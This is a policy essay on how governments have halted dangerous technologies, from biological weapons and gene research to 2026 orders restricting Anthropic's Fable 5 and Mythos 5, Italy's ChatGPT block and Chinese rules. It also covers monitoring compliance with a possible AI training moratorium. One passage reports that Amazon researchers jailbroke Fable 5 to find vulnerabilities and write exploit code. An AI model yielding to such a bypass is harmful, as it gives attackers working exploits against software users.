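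Nixon could end the biological weapons programme through the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) because the programme belonged to the armed forces he commanded. He said in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that he had just met congressional leaders from both houses and hoped the Senate would affirm the decisions. But he needed no statute or other vote to close the programme.

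The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years and confined its research to defence. Laboratories could still study dangerous agents to develop vaccines and detectors, so the order did not clearly separate defensive from offensive work. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in 1970, but in 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison despite the ban.

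This halt has lasted the longest of the five. The policy still stands, even though the Soviet Union secretly went on developing biological weapons. The halt also required less sacrifice than most of the others. The Pentagon was divided over the programme's value, and a country with thousands of nuclear weapons could do without biological ones. Companies stood to lose some contracts, but no industry depended on the work.

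### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared the work might create bacteria that could spread cancer or resist antibiotics. Participants at a 1973 conference published a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. In April 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On 26 July the group published an open letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments until an international conference could assess them.

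The scientists who called for the pause in recombinant DNA research had no power to punish anyone who refused. Many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed" and as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and banned a few.

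The pause worked in a small field whose members knew one another and depended on the same public funders. Those conditions were already changing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The federal guidelines bound researchers who received NIH money, while companies followed them voluntarily. A letter probably wouldn't have stopped everyone five years later, when competing firms had investors to satisfy.

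The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. In 2012 two groups reported making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers then paused H5N1 work for a year, as Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox. The White House announced a broader halt about four months after the first of these incidents became public.

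*U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), from the federal health department (HHS), covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious among mammals. HHS and other agencies withheld new funding for such work. They could not simply order every laboratory to stop, so they asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many scientists and left them unsure how to proceed.

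BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that the government expected to finish its review in 2015. The government did not adopt a new system for reviewing grants and lift the pause until December 2017, 38 months after imposing it. In the meantime, NIH exempted 10 of the 21 projects it had first halted. The pause mainly burdened the laboratories that had to wait.

In May 2025, an executive order by President Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a new policy, and ended it for such work in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight. Officials had 120 days to write the policy and missed the deadline. The order also asked for a plan to control research without federal funding, including proposals for any new laws needed. Unlike the funding suspension, halting that research might require an act of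 Congress.

### What the quick halts had in common

| Case | Who decided, and under what power | Time from trigger to stop | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German reactors, 2011 | Federal and state governments, under nuclear law | 7 days | 8 of 17 reactors | 3 months, then permanently |
| US grounding of the 737 MAX, 2019 | FAA, by emergency order | 3 days after the second crash, 135 after the first | Every aircraft of the type | About 20 months |
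| US biological weapons, 1969 | President, by directive | 181 days from the start of the review | Offensive work and stockpile | Still in force |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists, with no legal power | About 10 months from the first public letter | The riskiest experiments | 7 months |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | White House and health officials, through grants | About 4 months from the laboratory accidents | New federal funding for three kinds of virus | 38 months |

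The two governments that acted fastest already had the legal power to stop the activity. Officials at the FAA and in the German states supervised a few known operators and could order them to stop without asking a legislature to define an offence. The German government stretched its power and eventually lost in court, but the power fit its purpose closely enough to get the reactors switched off.

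Control over money or staff was nearly as useful. Nixon could close a programme he ran, and health officials could refuse grants without a new law. Both were slower than the FAA, though nobody was blocking them. Nixon's officials wanted a proper study first. After the health agencies stopped funding, they spent three years working out which experiments should resume.

Vivid accidents and public support seem to affect when governments use their powers. Governments acted within days of Fukushima and the second 737 MAX crash, but not within days of the first crash, which killed more people. In 1969 and 1974, people acted because of expected harm or criticism, without a recent catastrophe, but what they gave up had limited commercial value. The table has no case of a valuable private industry being halted before a serious accident.

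How officials wrote a halt also affected how long it lasted. The FAA's order and the gain-of-function pause stayed in force until someone ended them, so delay prolonged them. As written, the pause would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy (Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*). The German orders ran for three months, and the government had to get a statute passed to make the closures permanent.

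### Attempts that took decades

These halts are well known partly because they succeeded, so they can't show how often democracies manage to stop a dangerous technology. Germany's halt came after a much longer period of failed attempts to close its reactors. Citizens' groups were fighting nuclear power at the start of the 1970s, and in 1975 protesters occupied a building site at Wyhl for nine months. Opponents also sued, but higher courts usually restored licences that lower courts had struck down. The Greens entered parliament in 1983 and introduced a bill for immediate closure the next year, but the majority rejected it.

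The Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but the governing coalition rejected their closure bill too. Winter describes how a new coalition negotiated an exit with the power companies after 1998 and put it into law in 2002. That law let each plant operate for about 32 years, and in 2010 another government added an average of 12 more. The halt that took a week in 2011 therefore came after some four decades of protest and an earlier decision to leave nuclear power. Merkel was returning to an earlier policy under pressure, which is easier than building a majority for a new one.

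A halt can move an activity elsewhere, as happened after one of the rare court victories of Germany's anti-nuclear movement. Judges struck down several authorisations for the Mülheim-Kärlich nuclear plant after its operator had built it. The operator threatened to claim compensation, so the state agreed to let it produce the lost electricity at its other plants, which could then run longer.

A court can defeat a ban before it takes full effect, as happened with asbestos in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency prohibited most asbestos products in 1989, decades after doctors learned that the fibres cause cancer. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail. The agency did not ban chrysotile, the last type still in commercial use in the country, until 2024. Officials had to justify many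 separate bans on a profitable industry's products under a demanding legal test, while the FAA faced no comparable test when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

After several workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, the American seller of leaded petrol suspended sales in May 1925 and the government convened an expert committee. The committee found no sufficient reason for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The United States did not outlaw leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles until 1996. The pause depended on the seller's consent and on evidence of immediate harm, but most of the damage came from years of small doses. A pause on AI could fail in the same way if the government treated a short review without an accident as proof of safety.

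### Applying the cases to frontier AI

Like Germany's reactors, the largest training runs take place at a few large sites whose owners a government can identify, which helps a government enforce a halt. But no American agency licenses frontier training, so officials have no licence to suspend. Although the US government issued an order on Anthropic's models in June 2026, it has no permanent regulator for training comparable to the FAA. To act quickly, it would have to stretch a power that legislators wrote for another purpose. The Biblis case suggests that companies might comply anyway and seek compensation later, but an AI company that expected to lose its lead might immediately ask a court to suspend the order.

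These biology precedents apply less well to frontier AI. Berg's group could reach most of the relevant scientists with a letter, and health officials could withhold their grants. AI companies pay for their own research, and each has competitors who would profit if it stopped. The 2025 executive order left a gap for research without federal funding, and almost all frontier AI research would fall into that gap. Cutting public grants would mostly halt university work while the leading companies carried on.

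None of the five halts required a democracy to give up something it considered both highly profitable and essential to staying ahead of a rival. Nixon's decision involved a rival, but he was giving up a weapon that his own military had begun to doubt. The 737 MAX was a profitable private product, and Airbus gained from the grounding, but airlines could fly other aircraft and nobody believed that American security depended on keeping the model flying. American leaders today, by contrast, describe AI as the technology that will decide their contest with China.

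These cases are therefore good evidence that a democracy can order a halt quickly, but weaker evidence that it would order its AI companies to halt. A centralized state loses much of its speed advantage when a democracy has already created the legal power it needs. The United States grounded the 737 MAX two days after China did, and the delay came from its regulator's judgement, not from Congress or the courts. If Congress gave an agency standby authority to suspend large training runs, with court review afterwards, the slow legislative work would be done before an emergency began. AI companies would have strong reasons to oppose the bill while no emergency was in sight, and the history of asbestos suggests that they could delay it for a long time.

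## State orders that have already restricted AI developers

Reactors, airliners and Bitcoin mines are only analogies for frontier AI, but both centralized and less centralized governments have now restricted AI companies directly. The most abrupt order came from the United States, where such orders should in theory be harder to issue.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners who defend software against attack. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as a directive to cut off access for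 all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

That night Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, including Americans, though the order was about foreigners. It did so because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

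The department used its power under American law to require a licence before a company exports sensitive goods, software or know-how. It usually publishes lists of what it controls, but it can also write privately to a single company to say that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials have used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that the Anthropic directive was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

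If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The letter could therefore apply to Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised Anthropic's customers to trace every internal tool that might call on the models, because a foreign employee could be using the models without knowing it.

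In the letter, which Bloomberg obtained, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and said that the restriction would last until further notice (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg, reprinted in The Straits Times). He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, beyond citing laws on civilian technology that a hostile country's military could use for intelligence.

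The explanation emerged gradually. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and had used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration about this through its chief executive, Andy Jassy. A well-known figure had also posted a claimed jailbreak on X on 10 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico as reporting that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

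White House adviser David Sacks gave the clearest public statement of what the government wanted. According to InfoQ (2026), he hoped that Anthropic would fix the safety problem, the department would lift the control, and Fable would return to general release "as soon as possible". The government was therefore recalling a product for repair, and nothing in his statement suggests that it wanted AI development to slow down.

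Anthropic obeyed but objected the same day. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that applying that standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by frontier companies. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

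If those tests are right, the order removed very little danger. But the company that ran them was losing business while the models were off, and the government had not published its own account for outsiders to compare. Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

### Doubts about the legal power

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require licences when technology might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter covered everyone who was not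 a citizen or lawful resident of the United States, including people from allied countries such as Canada.

The harder legal question is whether a chatbot user has received an export. The model stays on the company's servers, and the user gets only an answer. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export unless it transferred technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power.

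A chatbot's answers may not count as a controlled release, even though users can copy some of the model's abilities from them without seeing its weights. In this process, called distillation, users ask a model an enormous number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a similar case. Under the export rules, a company that gives a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program has not made a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

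Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order and planned to seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). The 2018 act makes such cases difficult because it exempts export-control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion argued instead that the department had exceeded the authority Congress gave it. The company dropped the case after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the court never ruled on that argument.

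As with Germany's reactors, the halt took effect long before a court could rule on its legality. The power to issue such a letter is still untested, and the next company to receive one might challenge it.

Anthropic did fight another government measure. In February 2026 the administration designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. Anthropic sued in March, and Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures that month. On 27 August she ruled them illegal. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising the government (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The government was expected to contest the ruling, and a related case was still before an appeals court.

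Lin's ruling did not concern the Fable order and does not prove that the Commerce Department acted in bad faith. But Just Security noted that some people already suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, since it had left other companies' models alone. The letter gave no reasons, so outsiders could do little to test that suspicion. Officials who can secretly order one company to stop can act quickly, but they can use that power as easily to settle a grudge as to prevent a cyberattack.

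### Terms of release

Anthropic's staff began meeting officials within days. On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Bove reports that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, ending a legal restriction that had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

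By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic also says researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

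The government got commitments from Anthropic as well as a repair. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do these things or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and to set aside computing power for government research.

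On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this without publishing an order. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," Sam Altman wrote, but he had good reason to agree because his main rival had lost its two best models overnight two weeks earlier. The kind of threat that is said to keep Chinese companies obedient seems to have worked in the United States too.

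An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which companies could show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The Fable order made taking part look much more prudent. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. This wording resembles the language of licensing, although Congress had not created a licensing system. The administration has since relied on self-policing in its September accord with AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this as a light regulatory approach.

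With the June order, one cabinet secretary stopped an AI company by letter. No other veto player, in Tsebelis's terms, had to agree, and the courts could intervene only afterwards. This weakens the claim that a market democracy needs a new statute and a long court fight before it can do so.

But the letter stopped people from using two models. Anthropic kept the weights, and the letter did not forbid its American employees to use them or to train a successor. Export-control law regulates transfers, so it gives the government no obvious way to stop citizens from training a model in an American data centre. It could still do some damage to a research programme, because if the department applied a deemed-export rule to an unreleased model, the laboratory would have to take its foreign researchers off the project or get licences for them.

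The method also depends on who controls access to the model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide because customers reached it through servers that the company or its cloud partners controlled. Some European lawmakers called this an American "kill switch". If Anthropic had published the weights, a letter on the third day would have come too late to withdraw the model.

### Italy's order on ChatGPT and the Texas grid pause

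Three years earlier, on 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority (the Garante) ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, told people too little about the collection and did not check users' ages. European privacy law already let the authority suspend data processing immediately and impose large fines. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day.

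OpenAI could have gone to court but negotiated instead. The authority set out its conditions in April. OpenAI then improved its privacy notices, added an age check and gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and ChatGPT returned on April 28. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for the earlier violations, and the company said it would appeal.

The Garante objected mainly to how OpenAI had trained its models, but in practice its order closed a website to users in Italy. The models kept running for everyone else, and Italians could still reach them by disguising their location. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet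 blocks.

In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause works slowly, because companies can keep training models in data centres that already have power. It would matter more in a slowdown lasting years, when companies need new sites to train larger models. Texas also has a quicker option. A 2025 state law requires large new electricity users to be able to cut their demand during grid emergencies. Legislators wrote it to prevent blackouts, but it means that some future data centres will have equipment for switching them off. Using that equipment to stop a dangerous training run would require a different legal basis.

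### What China has ordered

China's restrictions on AI companies range from published rules to private instructions. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang writes that state agencies set AI policy, experts may advise within limits, and company founders have learned not to appear independent of the Party (Wang, 2026). She expects Beijing to be able to move quickly against products it considers socially harmful, such as chatbots that foster emotional dependence.

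China's rules on chatbots that imitate a human personality took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's largest AI developers, would disable custom humanlike agents as the deadline approached. A draft published by the internet regulator in December 2025 would have required these services to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to bring in a human when a user spoke of suicide. It would also have forbidden companies to design a service to make users dependent on it.

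ByteDance and Alibaba removed a whole feature, although the regulator's draft had mostly set conditions on how such services should behave. This may be another case of Chinese companies doing more than the rules require. They may also have removed it because checking huge numbers of user-designed characters would have cost more than the feature earned. Anthropic made a similar choice in June when it disabled its models for Americans as well as foreigners. Companies in both systems will give up more than an order requires if separating permitted uses from forbidden ones is too difficult.

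The Chinese rules took more than six months to go from draft to enforcement, far longer than the Fable letter, but they applied to every provider and gave companies time to prepare. They did not restrict general-purpose models, so ByteDance and Alibaba could keep training the models that the agents ran on.

Beijing used harsher methods in the case of Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents and had moved its headquarters to Singapore. The American company Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus. The Chinese government investigated the sale and, Wang reports, barred Manus executives from leaving China while it did so. It then blocked the deal on national security grounds, less than six months after Meta's announcement.

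An American official would normally need a criminal case and a judge to stop an executive from travelling. In a slowdown, an exit ban would address Barnett's worry about researchers moving abroad, but it works only on people who are still in the country. A founder who has watched the Manus case has a reason to leave China earlier and not come back, which would make the next ban less effective.

The Chinese government intervened in the Manus case to keep a promising company out of American hands. The intervention changed who could own the technology, but nothing suggests that the government wanted Manus to build it more slowly.

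China's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia chips comes closer to limiting frontier AI. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

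Chinese leaders were therefore willing to make their own AI companies' work harder. An American president who told Google and Microsoft to stop buying the best chips available would face loud public objections, while the Chinese companies mostly kept quiet. But the Chinese government wanted the companies to buy domestic chips so that the United States could no longer hold back China's AI industry. It accepted a short-term setback for faster progress later, so its aim was nearly the opposite of a slowdown.

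The pressure also did not stop companies from training models abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were doing so in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips.

### How the interventions compare

The table leaves out Texas, whose pause applied to electricity connections and was not addressed to any AI developer.

| Case | Power used | Time to effect | What stopped | Duration | Reason given | Route of appeal |
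|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Export-control letter | Hours | Access to both models worldwide | 18 days, with some Mythos access after 14 | National security, without details | Federal court, on narrow grounds |
| GPT-5.6, US, 2026 | Informal request | Before the full launch | General release | OpenAI expected weeks | Time to work out a release process, by OpenAI's account | None needed, since OpenAI could legally refuse |
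| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Privacy order | About a day | Access in Italy | About four weeks | Unlawful use of data and no age checks | Italian courts |
| Humanlike agents, China, 2026 | National rules | More than six months from draft | Custom agents at ByteDance and Alibaba | No end date | Emotional dependence and other harm to users | Courts cannot strike down national rules |
| Manus, China, 2026 | Investigation, exit bans and a blocked sale | Under six months from Meta's announcement | Sale to Meta | No end date for the block | National security | Security-review decisions are final by law |
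| Nvidia chips, China, 2025 | Summons and private instructions | Not public | Orders for certain chips | Changed with the chip and with trade policy | Security risks | No published order to challenge |

The fastest of these interventions came from democracies, but that does not mean democracies are faster in general. Sending one company a letter about a finished product is simpler than writing rules for an industry, and China also has quicker methods than the ones in its 2026 rules, as it showed with Ant Group in 2020. The American and Italian cases do show that elected governments can stop an AI product within a day if a regulator already has a power that roughly applies.

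The clearer difference came afterwards. Within two weeks of the Fable letter, Anthropic had publicly disputed the government's evidence, lawyers had questioned its authority and a customer had sued. Chinese critics take a greater risk. Wang recounts that the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, and suspended her social media account when she warned about surveillance and a planned national internet identity system.

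Public argument can correct a mistaken order, but it also puts pressure on officials to lift a justified one. The American and Italian halts each ended within about a month, once the company had made changes that satisfied officials. That is a good outcome if the problem is a weak safeguard or a missing privacy notice. If nobody knew how to fix the problem, the same pressure would encourage officials to accept a fix that did not work. China's restrictions have no fixed end, but a few officials could drop them without explaining why.

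All of these interventions concerned access, products, inputs or ownership. None of them stopped a frontier training run, and no government is publicly known to have ordered one to stop. The companies themselves decided on the training pauses of 2026. A government may still have given such an order in secret. The public learned of the Commerce Department's secret letter to Anthropic because customers lost a product they were using. A training run has no customers, so if Chinese officials ended one with a telephone call, people outside the company might not notice.

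## Local officials and competing AI companies

If Beijing ordered companies to stop training AI models, ministries would turn the order into rules, provinces and cities would apply them, and each company would decide how far to obey. Local officials may want a company to keep training because it brings them growth, and the company may fear that its rivals will keep training if it stops. China's leaders faced the same difficulty when they tried to reduce air pollution, and researchers have measured the results.

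### When defiance pays

In a simple model, a company obeys an order to slow down if the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds what it would gain by disobeying. Suppose a forbidden training run would earn a company 100 million yuan, the penalty is 500 million, and the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of finding out. The expected penalty is 50 million yuan, so the company gains by defying the order. If a campaign from the capital raises the chance of detection to 50 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 250 million and the company complies. When the inspectors leave, the chance falls back to 10 per cent and the company again has a financial reason to go ahead with the run.

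With these figures, the company changes its mind when the chance of detection passes 20 per cent. A leadership with few legal limits can make up for a lower chance by threatening a harsher penalty. At 10 per cent, any penalty above 1 billion yuan is enough, and the prospect of prison may deter more than a fine. This is an advantage of centralized control, but only if the company believes the threat. If the penalty is 1.5 billion yuan and managers expect the leaders to spare them half the time because the country needs their technology, the expected penalty at the same 10 per cent chance of detection is only 75 million yuan.

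The chance of detection depends partly on local officials whom national leaders cannot watch closely. If a city bureau spots half of all violations but reports only one in five of those it spots, Beijing learns of 10 per cent. This is the principal-agent problem again. The bureau's head weighs the jobs and tax revenue a company brings to his city against the risk that his superiors will learn he protected it.

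Real managers don't know these probabilities, and some obey because they agree with the order or are simply afraid. But the rule still separates the size of the threat, which a centralized state can easily increase, from the chance of detection, which it often has trouble raising.

### What automatic monitors revealed

For years, China's government judged city leaders partly on air quality while letting the cities' own environmental bureaus report the readings. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) checked the daily figures that cities reported between 2001 and 2010 for a suspicious break at the limit below which a day counted as a "blue-sky day". About half the cities had reported dubious levels of PM10 (particles no more than 10 micrometres across). However, this kind of test can detect only false reporting close to the limit.

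The government then automated the monitoring network, requiring 74 cities to connect their stations by the start of 2013 and another 116 by the start of 2014. Readings went to the central government in real time, and the system raised an alert when neighbouring stations gave conflicting readings. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) used the change to measure how much cities had been under-reporting pollution. It compared PM10 readings from just before and just after the exact switchover date in each of 123 cities, which had 654 stations in total. The stations kept the same PM10 equipment, so honest reports should have shown no sudden change.

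When monitoring was automated, reported PM10 jumped by an average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre, equal to 35 per cent of the average level reported after automation. Satellite measurements and monitors at American consulates in five Chinese cities showed no jump at the same moment, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. Some cities could have chosen a convenient date for the switch, so the economists separately examined 84 cities that had waited for the official deadline. The jump there was larger, at 57 micrograms.

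The economists found clear under-reporting in 33 of the 74 cities with good enough data to study individually, and it tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted places. Officials seem to have concentrated on PM10, which mattered for their careers because it nearly always determined the index by which the central government judged them. Reported nitrogen dioxide, which rarely determined the index, rose by only 6 per cent after automation, and reported sulphur dioxide did not clearly change.

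These results are mixed but fairly encouraging for the idea that a centralized state could enforce an AI slowdown. Fear of Beijing had not produced honest reports and may have encouraged false ones. But once the leaders recognised the problem, they were able to equip almost every large city with air monitors within about two years, and the improvement lasted. The equivalent for AI would be the monitoring hardware that Barnett proposes for data centres. Monitoring chips would be harder than monitoring air, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work.

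Better machines also did not remove the need for trustworthy people. In 2016 the central government took the stations away from city bureaus and hired six private firms to run them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, estimate that some local governments won these firms over, undoing between 65 and 130 per cent of the reform's improvement in the affected cities. In a discussion of the same title, Lin Yang (2026) argues that their evidence of collusion needs strengthening. She points out that the satellite data are too coarse to rule out a real, very local improvement around the stations.

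Democracies have the same problem, apparently on a smaller scale. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* tests whether American local governments skipped air monitoring on days when they expected pollution. Among more than 1,300 monitors, Rubin and Zou found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. The two countries' figures measure different behaviour, so they cannot show how much more honest American officials are, but they suggest that any government should be wary of letting local officials report on their own performance.

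### What inspection campaigns achieved

Accurate pollution readings are of little use if nobody acts on them. A local environmental bureau in China took its technical instructions from the bureau above it but depended on the city government for its budget and staff. If the mayor wanted a factory to keep running, the bureau had good reason to go easy on it. From 2016, Beijing sent its own teams to inspect both the factories and the officials who were supposed to regulate them. This was campaign-style enforcement, in which leaders order a short, intense effort and enforcement later loosens again.

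*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) found that sulphur dioxide at coal power plants in the targeted cities fell by 25 to 27 per cent on average during the month-long inspections of 2016 and 2017, then rose again once scrutiny ended. In an interview quoted in *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control*, the head of an environmental bureau in Chengdu compared the work to Tom and Jerry: "Jerrys don't behave when Tom's not around." An earlier version of *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* also found that the crackdowns were no more effective in the long run when citizens could complain about polluting plants.

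Pollution returned sooner at plants that answered to the central government than at those that answered to the city, which suggests that state ownership does not ensure obedience. One possible reason is that city officials had little power over a plant whose managers reported to a large state company in Beijing, while the central government was too far away to watch it every day. If so, local inspectors might find a frontier AI laboratory owned by the central government harder to control than a private one.

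Other studies disagree about how long the benefits lasted. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that city air stayed cleaner after the first round of inspections, with improvements mainly in PM10 and sulphur dioxide. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found a rather limited effect overall, with no significant fall in sulphur dioxide. The studies measured pollution in different places and periods, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but together they give no firm answer.

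There is better evidence that repeated inspections weakened the privileges of important companies. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023) uses confidential ministry records on individual firms. Before the central inspections, firms that contributed more to a city's industrial output broke emission standards more often, even though automatic monitors were recording their emissions. The ministry therefore knew about the violations, but the local bureau decided whether to punish them. After the inspections began, the larger contributors no longer broke the standards more often than other firms, even between visits.

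They attribute this to Beijing repeatedly sending teams without announcing when the next would come. The compliance rule leads to the same conclusion if a company cannot hide its violation before inspectors arrive. If campaigns are under way a third of the time, at unpredictable moments, the average chance of detection is about 23 per cent and the expected penalty is about 117 million yuan. That is enough to deter a company that would gain 100 million yuan from a violation, even though enforcement is weak the other two-thirds of the time.

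Putting local regulators under a higher level of government may also help. In 2016, China began transferring control of environmental enforcement from counties to the cities above them. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources* finds that this could reduce air pollution, probably by weakening local elites' influence over the agencies, since the agencies didn't get more resources.

Intermittent enforcement works better for air pollution than for AI, because a company that trains a dangerous model between campaigns still has the model when the inspectors return. A halt on training would need inspectors or reliable monitors in place all the time.

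### Enforcing a moratorium treaty in China

These problems could arise under *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI. The plan begins with a 20-year moratorium, adopted by treaty, on the most powerful AI models. Each country would have a regulator with "adequate independence" from politicians and the power to stop a training run, revoke a developer's licence, prosecute individuals, or dissolve a company and auction its assets.

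China is unlikely to create a regulator of that kind. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which oversee much of its AI policy, answer to the Party leadership and cannot overrule it. While the leaders want a moratorium, this dependence could help the regulators enforce it, because a company that resisted them would be resisting the Party. But if the leaders turn to other priorities, a laboratory and its political allies might obtain a lenient reading of one safety test, then a delayed inspection, until the regulator no longer enforced most of the rule, even though it was never repealed.

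A regulator may not need full independence if it has expertise and outside scrutiny. China's nuclear safety regulator sits inside a government ministry, yet the country's civil nuclear industry is widely regarded as well regulated. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit some Chinese nuclear facilities. A similar arrangement for AI would be more plausible than one that required the Party to create a rival to its own authority, though training enough inspectors would take years.

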